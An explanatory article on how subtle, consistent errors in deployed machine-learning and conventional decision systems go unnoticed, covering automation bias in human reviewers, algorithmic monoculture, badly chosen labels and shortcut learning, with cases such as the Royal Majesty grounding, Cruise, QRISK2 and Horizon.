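# Undetected subtle errors in deployed machine-learning systems, and automation bias in the people who check them

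## Deployed classifiers, decision support and the people who check them

A classifier is a program that assigns each case it receives to a category, such as "fraud" or "legitimate" for a card payment, or "normal" or "needs a second look" for an X-ray. Most classifiers in use today are machine-learning models. A training procedure, not a developer, derived their sorting rules from many past cases for which somebody had already recorded the right category. Hospitals, welfare offices, insurers, employers and software companies run these models on live cases. Sometimes the model's output decides the case. When the output goes instead to a person who formally makes the decision, the system is called decision support.

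All models make mistakes, so organisations rely on people to catch them. Engineers will investigate within hours if a hiring model starts rejecting every applicant, but a model that consistently scores one group slightly too low may run for a long time before anyone asks why.

### From a case to a score to a decision

A classifier usually computes a score, commonly a probability between 0 and 1, before it assigns a category. For an insurance claim, it might base the score on the amount, the date and the claimant's history. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, guidance for companies from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission, describes how a model produces probability scores and an application built around it uses them to make predictions, take decisions or trigger actions. To turn a score into a decision, the application needs a threshold. With a threshold of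 0.7, a claim that scores 0.71 goes to an investigator and a claim that scores 0.69 gets paid. Someone has to choose the threshold, because the model does not set it.

Judging the results requires ground truth, the correct answer for each case, which may arrive months later or never. In an invented example, an insurer has ground truth for 1,000 claims, of which 20 were fraudulent.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
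|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 16 | 4 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Honest claims | 49 (false positives) | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

A false positive is an honest claim that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a fraudulent one that it misses. The base rate is the share of all cases that belong to the category sought, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. This classifier catches 80% of the frauds and flags only 5% of the honest claims, but about three in four of its flags are wrong (49 of 65) because honest claims are so much more common. At a base rate of 20%, the same classifier would flag 160 frauds and 40 honest claims, so four in five flags would be right. Overall accuracy is even more misleading, because the classifier in the table classifies 947 claims correctly, while a rule that flagged nothing would classify 980 correctly.

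Lowering the threshold catches more frauds but also accuses more honest people. The right setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and to whom. Suade Labs, which sells regulatory-reporting software to financial institutions, generally tunes its model to accept false positives in order to avoid false negatives, but PDPC reports that the firm's own research found users who wanted the opposite. The setting should also take into account the base rate, meaning how common the condition is. The human-factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley observed in 1997 that people commonly neglect automation because of its false alarms, and that these often occur because designers set the trade-off without considering how rare the condition is.

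### Who makes the decision

There are three broad levels of human involvement in such a system. In the first, the system only makes recommendations and a person approves each decision. PDPC calls this "human-in-the-loop", and gives the example of a doctor who consults a model about an unfamiliar condition and then makes the final diagnosis. In the second, the system acts while a person watches and can take over ("human-over-the-loop", or "on-the-loop"), as a driver does with satellite navigation. In the third, no person is involved. Grab, a ride-hailing company based in Singapore, allocates trips to drivers this way. It makes over 5,000 allocations a minute, and it reasoned that nobody could review them at that speed and that a poor one does little harm.

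These labels describe formal powers, and practice can differ from them. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) borrows the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions made under the influence of a system's recommendations. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, began using in 2017 to sort suspects by risk of reoffending. Officers still decided between custody and rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. Frequent agreement does not prove that they had stopped thinking, since people also agree with good advice. Distinguishing the two requires looking at cases in which the advice was wrong.

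The arrangement also determines which errors a person can see. If the insurer's investigators review only flagged claims, they see all 49 false positives but none of the four missed frauds, which the insurer pays along with 931 honest claims.

### Known failures, undetected errors and consistent errors

A known failure is an error that users or operators have noticed and can act on. An undetected error is a wrong output that looks normal and that nobody responsible has recognised as wrong. If an insurer rejects an honest claim, for example, the claimant knows that something went wrong, but the error stays undetected until the complaint reaches someone who can trace it to the model. Time to detection is how long the error continues before that happens.

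An error is known if people have found it, and subtle if the output is close to the right answer or looks ordinary. Subtle errors often go undetected, but some are known. For example, claims staff may know that a model scores broken windscreens three points too high, and subtract three points every time. Large errors can also go unnoticed, and one such error caused a cruise ship to run aground.

On June 10, 1995 the *Royal Majesty*, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, struck a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers believed they were some 17 miles away. In NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the cruise line, US accident investigators traced the error to an antenna cable that had separated 52 minutes after the ship left port. The satellite-positioning receiver lost its signal and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position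 from course and speed. The autopilot was not programmed to handle this change of mode, so it stopped correcting for wind and current. The console kept displaying a position that looked like any other. Nobody died, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

A machine-learning model can go wrong in much the same way, though none was involved on that bridge. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 paper on medical systems, describes a usually reliable model that meets a patient unlike those in its training data. The model may not "fail safely" by stopping or signalling doubt, and may instead predict a low risk of cancer with full confidence, which a busy clinician has little reason to question.

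A consistent error is one that the system repeats on every case of the same kind. The errors on the 49 honest claims may be unrelated, or 40 of them may involve people who had recently moved house, because the model treats two addresses as a sign of fraud. The table's four numbers, and any error rate calculated from them, are the same either way. But in the second case the classifier is wrong every time about people who have just moved, and it will be wrong about next month's movers too. Once somebody spots the pattern, though, they can look for a single cause, which they can't do when the errors are unrelated.

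### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a 2024 study of hiring, quotes the definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

Automation bias leads to two kinds of human error, which Skitka defines in *Automation*, a research report for NASA. An omission error happens when people fail to notice a problem because the aid failed to detect it. A commission error happens when people follow an automated directive without verifying it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. A clerk who pays an obviously forged claim because the model did not flag it makes an omission error. It is a commission error if the clerk refuses an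 honest claim because the model flagged it, even though the proof of purchase is in the file. False negatives and false positives, by contrast, are the classifier's mistakes, and a competent check can stop them from going further.

Omission errors appear to be more than ordinary inattention. Skitka tested this with 80 students on a simulated flight task. Students with a monitoring aid missed on average 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six.

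Complacency is reduced checking of a system that people believe to be reliable. It overlaps with automation bias, but researchers studied the two separately for years, until Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a joint explanation in terms of attention in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Complacency covers only the failure to check, whereas automation bias also covers a person who checks, sees contrary evidence and follows the system anyway. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026), Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx call failing to look "weak" automation bias and overriding what one has seen "strong" automation bias. They connect this distinction with a disagreement about whether people use the system's output to save mental effort or because they trust the system more than its performance warrants. The distinction matters in practice because more time to look should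 help a reviewer who is not looking, but may not help one who looks and then defers to the system.

Accepting a wrong output is not always a case of bias. Jovchevski and colleagues require that the person could have found and recognised contrary evidence with reasonable effort. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had such evidence. A buoy failed to appear where the second officer expected it, lookouts reported unfamiliar lights and then discoloured water ahead, and a separate radio-navigation receiver on board would have given him a position to compare. The NTSB accordingly listed overreliance on automation first among the probable causes, along with poor training and poor design. A clerk who sees only a score has no such evidence, and one with two hundred files to clear by five o'clock has little time to look for it. Telling either of them to be more sceptical will not help much. For this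 sort of reason, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines technical design and organisations as well as users.

People also sometimes rely too little on automation. Parasuraman and Riley called this "disuse" and called overreliance "misuse". Later researchers have documented "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen an algorithm err discount its advice even though it outperforms them. A reviewer who often overrules the system is therefore not necessarily checking it well.

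### From control rooms to language models

Concern about undetected errors in automated systems predates machine learning. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described chemical plants and similar processes where automation had left the operator to monitor equipment that seldom failed. She noted that automatic control can "camouflage" a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, and concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

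The experiments on automation bias came from aviation. In a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. Mosier and Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in 1996. A year later, Parasuraman and Riley added "abuse" to "misuse" and "disuse" as terms for poor use of automation. Abuse is when designers and managers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator.

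Medical researchers began to study automation bias as computers started interpreting electrocardiograms and checking prescriptions. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment, found that correct computer support cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found that AI advice generally improved the estimates of 28 pathology experts, but that wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement in about 7% of cases.

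Language models add a further difficulty, because their wrong answers are fluently written and sometimes come with references. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 paper on infectious-disease consultations, predicted that doctors would easily overlook these fabrications. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians used a model that cites its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but in 23 of 736 decisions a physician changed a right answer to a wrong one. Most recently, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) applied the same concepts to a language model in the human checker's role, examining whether a model that audits software with a scanning tool relies too much on the tool.

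The early findings may not apply directly to these settings. Skitka told the students that their gauges were always accurate, so they could find the right answer by checking the screen. Radiologists and welfare officers seldom have such a reliable instrument. The evidence against the system's output may be scattered, ambiguous or absent, which makes an error harder to find and makes it harder to show afterwards that the reviewer was biased.

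Whether an unnoticed error does more harm than an obvious one depends partly on the reviewer's catch rate, the share of the system's errors that the reviewer notices and corrects. A high catch rate keeps even a consistent error short-lived, so its subtlety matters little, but with a low catch rate the error can last as long as the system runs. EDPS warns that flawed algorithms often produce subtle problems that even well-trained users miss. The medical experiments are less clearly discouraging, since the same physicians who sometimes followed bad advice still did better with the system than without it.

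## Why an unnoticed error can do more harm than an obvious one

The harm that a fault does depends on how long it runs as well as on how many decisions it spoils each day. A rough estimate needs four quantities:

total harm = decisions per day × added error rate × harm per error × days until corrected

The added error rate is the share of decisions that the fault turns from right to wrong and that no reviewer catches. The last quantity includes both the time to detect the fault and the time to repair it.

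Suppose an insurer's system makes 10,000 decisions a day. A bad update raises its error rate by 20 percentage points, many people complain, and engineers restore the old version after one day. The update has caused 2,000 extra wrong decisions. A different update raises the error rate by only half a percentage point, which adds 50 wrong decisions a day, and nobody notices for two years. By then it has caused 36,500, about 18 times as many.

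| Fault | Added error rate | Extra wrong decisions per day | Days until corrected | Total wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 20 points | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Subtle, found after a month | 0.5 points | 50 | 30 | 1,500 |
| Subtle, found at the break-even time | 0.5 points | 50 | 40 | 2,000 |
| Subtle, found after two years | 0.5 points | 50 | 730 | 36,500 |

After 40 days, the subtle fault has done more total harm than the obvious one. This break-even time is the same for small and large insurers, because the number of decisions multiplies both totals equally. It gets shorter if people fix the obvious fault faster. If engineers undo that fault in an hour, the break-even time falls to 40 hours.

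How long real errors last varies widely. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a study of the infrastructure that serves language models, reports that engineers learn within minutes of faults that crash a server or return an error code, and typically resolve them within hours or days. Faults that return a normal-looking response trigger no alert and persist. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 such failures over eight weeks in a personal assistant built on language models. In one, a model treated a logged error page as news and sent the user an analysis of an industry crisis that had never happened. The failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days, so some fell well short of a 40-day break-even. But a person looking at the system's output caught roughly 70% of them, and an insurance claimant, who sees only one decision, is much less able to notice a pattern.

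### Errors that fall on the same people

A small rise in the overall error rate can mean a large risk for a small group. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a day, and a fault causes 50 extra errors, all among people who have recently moved house. If these people make up 2% of cases, the fault raises the error rate for those 200 people by 25 percentage points and doesn't affect the other 9,800. A manager who tracks overall accuracy might see it fall only from 95% to 94.5%.

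Consistent errors also make a second attempt less useful. If errors fell at random on one decision in 200, a person who applied twice would have a 1 in 40,000 chance of getting two wrong answers. That chance rises to 1 in 200 if the system repeats its error whenever the same case comes back. The second refusal may well do more harm than the first, because by then the person has spent their savings or missed a deadline, and a single figure for harm per error leaves out this difference.

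Asking the same model several times and taking the majority view doesn't help much either. If N forecasters make errors with an average pairwise correlation of ρ, together they are worth about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same language model, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. In the experiment, a market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%. The difference is within the margin of error, so the nine extra copies probably did no harm, but they did no good either, because the copies tended to be right or wrong together.

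### One model used by many institutions

Someone wrongly rejected by one employer can usually try another. But the writer Cathy O'Neil describes Kyle Behm, an American job applicant who was repeatedly rejected and eventually learned that all the firms he had applied to used the same hiring algorithm. It had apparently detected his mental health condition and lowered his score because of it.

When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms that share components, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed mathematically that it can lower the overall quality of decisions even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the alternative for each firm alone. A second firm adds new information about the job candidates if it uses its own method, but not if it copies the first firm's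 ranking.

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measured outcome homogenization, the extent to which the same individuals or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. Sharing training data reliably increased it, more so for individuals than for groups. Adapting models from one large general-purpose model had mixed results, which depended on the method of adaptation. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, 2023) examined eleven datasets of text, images and speech, and found that some users get a wrong result from every available model. Improvements to individual models rarely helped these users, which suggests that developers were mostly fixing errors that some competitor's model already avoided.

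The most direct evidence comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), which tracked real applicants at multiple companies that used screening models from one vendor, pymetrics. An applicant would need to submit 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. If the decisions were independent, 10 would be enough. The rejections may have been correct, since employers using separate, sensible methods would also tend to agree about a weak candidate. But an applicant whom the model scores wrongly faces the same odds as one whom it scores correctly.

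Human prejudice is often less uniform than the bias of a shared model. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) cites a 2022 study of American employers in which the callback rate for Black applicants was on average 2.1 percentage points lower than for white applicants, but the gap varied widely between employers. An applicant could therefore avoid the most biased employers by applying elsewhere. If those employers all adopted one language model with the same average bias, the average gap would not change, but applicants could no longer find a less biased employer among them.

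Buying models from different vendors may not make their errors independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are. The study measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing else in common. Some models had also apparently seen some of the answers in training. Jo (2026) argues more generally in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expected, since even two unrelated models will both fail on hard questions and both succeed on easy ones.

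Raghavan has since become one of the main sceptics about the harm of monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs, ten will end up without one whether or not the firms share an algorithm. In their example, two firms hire in turn from three candidates. If the firms share a ranking, there are six possible rankings, and a given candidate comes last and goes jobless in two of them. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 combinations, and the same candidate goes jobless in 12, so the chance is one in three either way. They add that a shared algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and remove, because the outcomes follow from one ranking rather than the interaction of many. They accept one objection, that a variety of algorithms brings in more information than a single one of the same quality.

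The argument about numbers is convincing for jobs, where one applicant's loss is another's gain, but not for fraud detection or medical diagnosis, where there is no fixed quota. When every hospital's software misses the same unusual tumour, no other patient gets a better diagnosis in exchange. Even in hiring, it matters whether the ten people left out this year are the same ten as last year. A single ranking does seem easier to audit, but that helps detect errors only if someone examines its decisions.

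### How people react to errors they can see

Obvious errors tend to be short-lived because people react to them. The best-known evidence is *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies with about 2,370 participants. In three studies, participants forecast how well business students had done on their course, and in the other two they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Some participants first watched a statistical model make forecasts and saw the right answers. Others made or saw human forecasts, either instead of the model's or as well as them, and some saw no forecasts at all. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or a person's would determine their bonus.

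Participants who had seen the model perform, and therefore err, were less likely to choose it. The 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though 83% of them saw it beat the human. Seeing a human make mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human.

This reaction limits the damage from a bad model, but it does harm when the model is good. The human forecasters in these studies made 15–29% more error than the model on the student task and 90–97% more on the airline task. Someone who abandons a good model after one obvious mistake goes back to making worse decisions, possibly for years. The formula above leaves out this harm from obvious errors.

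More recent work suggests that the reaction is weaker than the 2015 results imply. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, with one, three or five failures. The participants then bid to use the tool on a task that paid 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. People did respond to errors, but the average bid was only six cents lower after five failures than after one. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from two decades of experiments and found a small average aversion to AI (effect size −0.21) that varied with the setting. Another large meta-analysis, summarised by MIT Sloan, found that people prefer AI when they think it more capable than a person and the task needs no personal touch. Many of the routine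 sorting jobs that organisations give to classifiers could meet both conditions.

Employees also can't always stop using a system that their employer has bought. The correction then has to come from managers, engineers or regulators, and they too need to know about an error before they can respond to it.

### A robotaxi collision and a heart-risk calculator

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but struck her. Its software mistook the impact for a collision from the side, and the taxi tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. These details come from a law firm's report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator.

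Cruise's alert system began paging staff within 20 minutes. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer told colleagues about the dragging. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on October 16, and on October 24 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles immediately suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise then paused driverless operations in all its markets, and by November 2 it had filed a recall of all 950 cars to change the software. The faulty software was therefore out of service about a month after it first hurt anyone. In December the company cut 24% of its workforce. Fortune (2024) reported a $1.5 million penalty the following September, and on December 10, 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding the service (Mathews, 2024, *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business*).

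A visible error does not explain all of this. The law firm blamed the suspension largely on Cruise's dealings with regulators, in which staff had played a video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives both unsafe vehicles and misrepresentation as grounds, and NHTSA imposed the penalty for incomplete crash reports. GM's stated reasons for pulling out, according to ABC News' *GM scraps Cruise's robotaxi service* (2024), were the cost of expansion and growing competition. Visible errors alone had also led to rather little action a couple of months earlier. The Robot Report lists Cruise cars blocking traffic, getting stuck in wet cement and colliding with an emergency vehicle that summer, after which the state ordered the company to run fewer of them.

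QRISK2 is a calculator that British doctors use to estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. It applies a fixed formula and does not use machine learning. SystmOne, a record system for general practitioners made by the company TPP, could fill in the calculator from the patient's medical record. Errors in how SystmOne matched the record's codes to the calculator's fields made some scores wrong. TPP identified the errors in April 2016. A letter to practices, published by Pulse, a magazine for doctors, warned that scores going back to 2009 might be inaccurate.

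TPP put the number of affected patients at 260,000 to 270,000, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected*. Spread evenly over seven years, that is around 100 patients a day nationally, but only one every three or four weeks in any one practice. A slightly wrong risk score looks like any other score. If a patient with a low score later has a heart attack, that doesn't show the score was wrong, because a few low-risk patients always will. A doctor who cleared the form and typed in the details by hand would have got a correct score, but few doctors would have had reason to do the same calculation twice.

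The fault went undetected for about seven years. Once it was known, the medicines regulator, the MHRA, had the tool disabled, and TPP fixed the fault within roughly two months, by June 9, 2016.

These two cases don't show which kind of error does more harm in general. Cruise's fault severely injured one person. The QRISK2 fault affected more than a quarter of a million, some of whom may have gone without a useful drug or taken one they didn't need, but MHRA (2016) judged the overall risk to them to be low. A low risk to each patient could still mean a fair number of heart attacks across the whole group. The regulator's statement doesn't estimate how many, but if the wrong score led to one avoidable heart attack per 10,000 affected patients, for example, there would have been about 26.

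### When the obvious error is worse

In the worked comparison, every error does the same amount of harm. The obvious fault would be worse if each of its 2,000 errors did a little over 18 times as much harm as each of the subtle fault's 36,500. That condition could easily be met, since a wrong dose that kills a patient is far more than 18 times as bad as a claim that an insurer pays a week late. For systems that can kill people immediately, such as vehicles, it makes sense to worry about obvious faults first, because a quick repair does nothing for those already hurt.

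Many subtle errors do no harm. If an insurer investigates every claim that scores above 0.7, a fault that moves a score from 0.31 to 0.33 does not affect whether the claim is investigated. Only errors that move a score across the threshold, or that mislead a person who reads the score itself, can do harm. An auditor who finds that a model's scores are consistently off has therefore not yet shown that the errors harmed anyone.

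A known error can also do as much harm as an unnoticed one if people leave it in place. Half a point of added error does the same damage over two years either way, except that people who know about it can work around it. This seems to have been an open question with QRISK2. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reported that the regulator would look into whether the tool had stayed active too long after problems came to light.

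A much graver case is Horizon, the accounting system that the UK Post Office used from 1999, which was also conventional software. Its false shortfalls led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 sub-postmasters, the people who ran local post offices. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, classes this as a silent failure because the auditors treated the system's output as the truth. But sub-postmasters who knew they had taken no money had good reason to suspect the accounts. They could not correct them, and the people who could did not accept that anything was wrong. Detecting an error leads to an earlier correction only if someone able and willing to act on it finds out.

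### How many failures go unnoticed

Bajaj also defines "evaluation blindness": a system shows it to a failure if its measurements look the same during the failure as in normal operation, and no other signal reveals the difference. In symbols, let *s* be the failing state and *M* a measurement, such as an accuracy score or an alert. The operators are blind to *s* if, for every measurement *M* they have in place, *M*(*s*) is statistically indistinguishable from the values that *M* takes in normal operation.

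Blindness to a failure is "incidental" if the available data would reveal the failure but nobody has set up the right measurement, and "structural" if no measurement based on those data could reveal it. An insurer is incidentally blind if it records who has moved house but never compares the error rates for movers and non-movers. It is structurally blind if it pays fraudulent claims and never receives any information that distinguishes them from honest ones.

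Bajaj collected 36 incidents from court documents, regulatory filings, company reports and the press, and classified 19 of them (53%) as silent. In a silent incident, no alert fired, and an audit, a complaint or a manual review revealed the failure. The dataset also includes 14 synthetic composites, which Bajaj excludes from this figure.

The 53% is weak evidence. Even if the 36 incidents were a random sample, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 37% and 68%. Five of the 19 silent incidents are failures of the evaluation system, which are silent by definition. Without that class, the share drops to 14 of 31, or 45%. Bajaj alone decided which incidents were silent. A second engineer labelled only the type of failure, for 20 incidents, and agreed on all of them. The silent incidents also differ widely in duration. They include a March 2023 change in the behaviour of OpenAI's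 GPT-4 that developers reported after about a week, and Horizon, which went on for years.

A larger collection would not solve the problem, because a database contains only incidents that somebody eventually noticed. Nobody knows how many errors remain undetected. Wu acknowledges the same gap in the 22 failures from the personal-assistant system, since each had to be discovered before anyone could write a post-mortem about it. This gap lowers the recorded share of silent failures.

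Other kinds of selection push the 53% figure up. Most crashes and outages end within hours and never reach a court or a newspaper, so public records leave out many obvious failures too. Wu also left out crashes that were immediately obvious, treating them as routine operations. Because there are biases in both directions and no way to measure either, the true figure could be higher or lower than 53%.

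Incident counts also give a poor idea of how many faults are active at a given moment. Suppose a company introduces one obvious fault and one subtle fault each month, and fixes each obvious fault in a day while each subtle one lasts two years. Its incident log will eventually list equal numbers of each. But on most days, 24 subtle faults will be active and no obvious ones.

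## How a trained model comes to make consistent errors

The faults in QRISK2 and Horizon were mistakes in conventional software. A trained model can make consistent errors even when its code does exactly what the developers intended. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its average error on past cases as small as possible:

average error = [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)] / n

Here x₁ is the information about the first case, y₁ is its recorded answer (the label), f is the model, and L measures how far the model's answer is from the label. Developers then check the model on a test set, usually cases they held back from the same collection. Neither training nor this test shows whether the label records what the organisation wants to know, or whether the patterns in the collection hold anywhere else.

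### Predicting the wrong thing

A model learns to predict whatever the label records. The best-known case of a badly chosen label is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to pick patients for care-management programmes, which provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this type to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such algorithm's inputs, outputs and label, which researchers rarely get to see.

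The algorithm was given a patient's age, sex and insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but not the patient's race. It was trained to predict the patient's total medical cost in the following year. The hospital used this predicted cost as a measure of need, automatically identifying patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment and asking doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

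The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their later costs and health. The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, while White patients had 3.8. This was because Black patients received less care for the same level of illness, and so cost about $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions. A model that predicts these costs accurately must therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

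Diagnosis counts are an imperfect measure of health too, because people who seldom see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses. The counts would tend to understate illness among patients with poor access to care, so the true gap may be larger. Blood pressure and blood-sugar readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

In a simulation, the researchers swapped healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual conditions, which no model knows in advance, so the figure overstates what a better algorithm could achieve. The researchers also trained new models on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was cost, and 26.7% when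 it was the number of active chronic conditions.

Doctors' judgement corrected little of this error. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the programme. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen the patients with the most predicted illness at each score level.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Replacing the cost label with an index of health and cost, while keeping the same inputs and training method, reduced one measure of the bias by 84%. Routine checks were unlikely to have found the problem earlier. An industry evaluation of the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, had judged them by how well they predicted cost.

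### Groups hidden inside a label

A label can also be correct but too coarse. Suppose a model is correct on 97% of cases in a group that makes up 98% of the total, and on 60% of the remaining 2%. Its overall accuracy is 0.98 × 97% + 0.02 × 60% = 96.3%, compared with 97% if it did equally well on both groups. On a test set of 1,000 cases, the margin of error is about one percentage point, so a developer could easily mistake the difference for chance, even though the small group produces about a fifth of all the errors.

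Training does little to fix this, because it minimises the average error. Raising the small group's accuracy from 60% to 97% would add only 0.74 percentage points to overall accuracy. If the same adjustment lowered the large group's accuracy by 0.8 points, overall accuracy would fall slightly. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) gives mathematical examples in which a simple model's accuracy on a rare group falls towards zero as the group gets rarer, even though another model of the same type would classify nearly every case correctly. Developers who know which cases belong to the rare group can give it more weight in training, but that helps less if its cases resemble those of another category.

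Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, looked for such groups in medical images. One model detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall but only 90% of the subtle ones. The 90% figure is based on about four misses among just 38 subtle fractures, though the difference was statistically significant.

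Their most worrying example was pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The label covered both untreated patients and patients whom doctors had already treated, usually by inserting a tube to drain the air. About 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain. A radiologist who reviewed the model's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had none.

The researchers then measured the model's AUC for each group. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The model did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, since an untreated pneumothorax can kill, whereas a treated one is usually harmless.

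Some hidden groups matter much less. In the same paper, a model for limb X-rays had an AUC of 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, compared with 0.91 for all abnormalities. The original labels marked only 60% of the joint-disease cases as abnormal. The researchers suggest that radiologists often leave out findings they consider unimportant. If so, the model partly learned to leave them out too.

### Shortcuts

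The drain in the pneumothorax images probably served as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but lacks the intended connection to it. A model that relies on a shortcut fails when the feature is absent or no longer correlates with the label. Scanners, imaging procedures and hospital routines can leave such features in medical images, according to *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026).

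*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple example from a 2019 study of skin-cancer detection. A model trained on photographs of skin lesions came to rely heavily on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around some lesions they judged to be cancerous. This worked well on that collection of photographs because the ink indicated the doctor's opinion, which may have drawn on information that was not in the picture. In practice, people would use the model to help form that opinion, before anyone had marked the skin, so the model could give a melanoma without ink too low a score.

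The presence of a suspicious feature in the data does not prove that the model uses it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes a shortcut from a spurious correlation, which can exist in the data without affecting the model. Even if researchers can work out from a model's internal numbers which hospital an image came from, the model's answers may not depend on the hospital. Better evidence comes from changing the feature, for example by imaging the same tissue on two scanners. By this standard, the evidence on chest drains is suggestive but incomplete, since X-rays with drains might be easier to classify for some other reason.

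### Equal test scores, different behaviour

When a shortcut is the best predictor in the training data, as the ink may have been, any model that fits those data well will tend to use it. Often, though, the data allow several equally good solutions, just as x + y = 10 can be solved by 5 and 5 or by 2 and 8. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process "underspecified" if it can produce many models that do equally well on the test set. Which one a developer gets may depend on the random numbers that the training starts from.

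They tested this by training ten models to detect diabetic eye disease, using the same data and method but different random starting numbers in the last stage of training. The models' accuracy varied little on the standard test set but more on images from a fifth type of camera, which was absent from the training data. Two of the models gave almost equally reliable probabilities for the four camera types in the training data but differed markedly on the fifth.

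The same thing happened with BERT, a language model released by Google in 2018. The researchers trained 100 versions to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and all scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then measured how closely each version's associations between gender and profession matched American employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and had almost no relationship to the test score. A developer who picked the version with the best score would therefore be choosing the strength of its gender stereotypes more or less at random.

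The evidence was weaker for skin conditions. Accuracy on different skin types varied among ten identically trained models, but the variation clearly exceeded chance for only one of four skin types. With four comparisons, that one result could also be due to chance.

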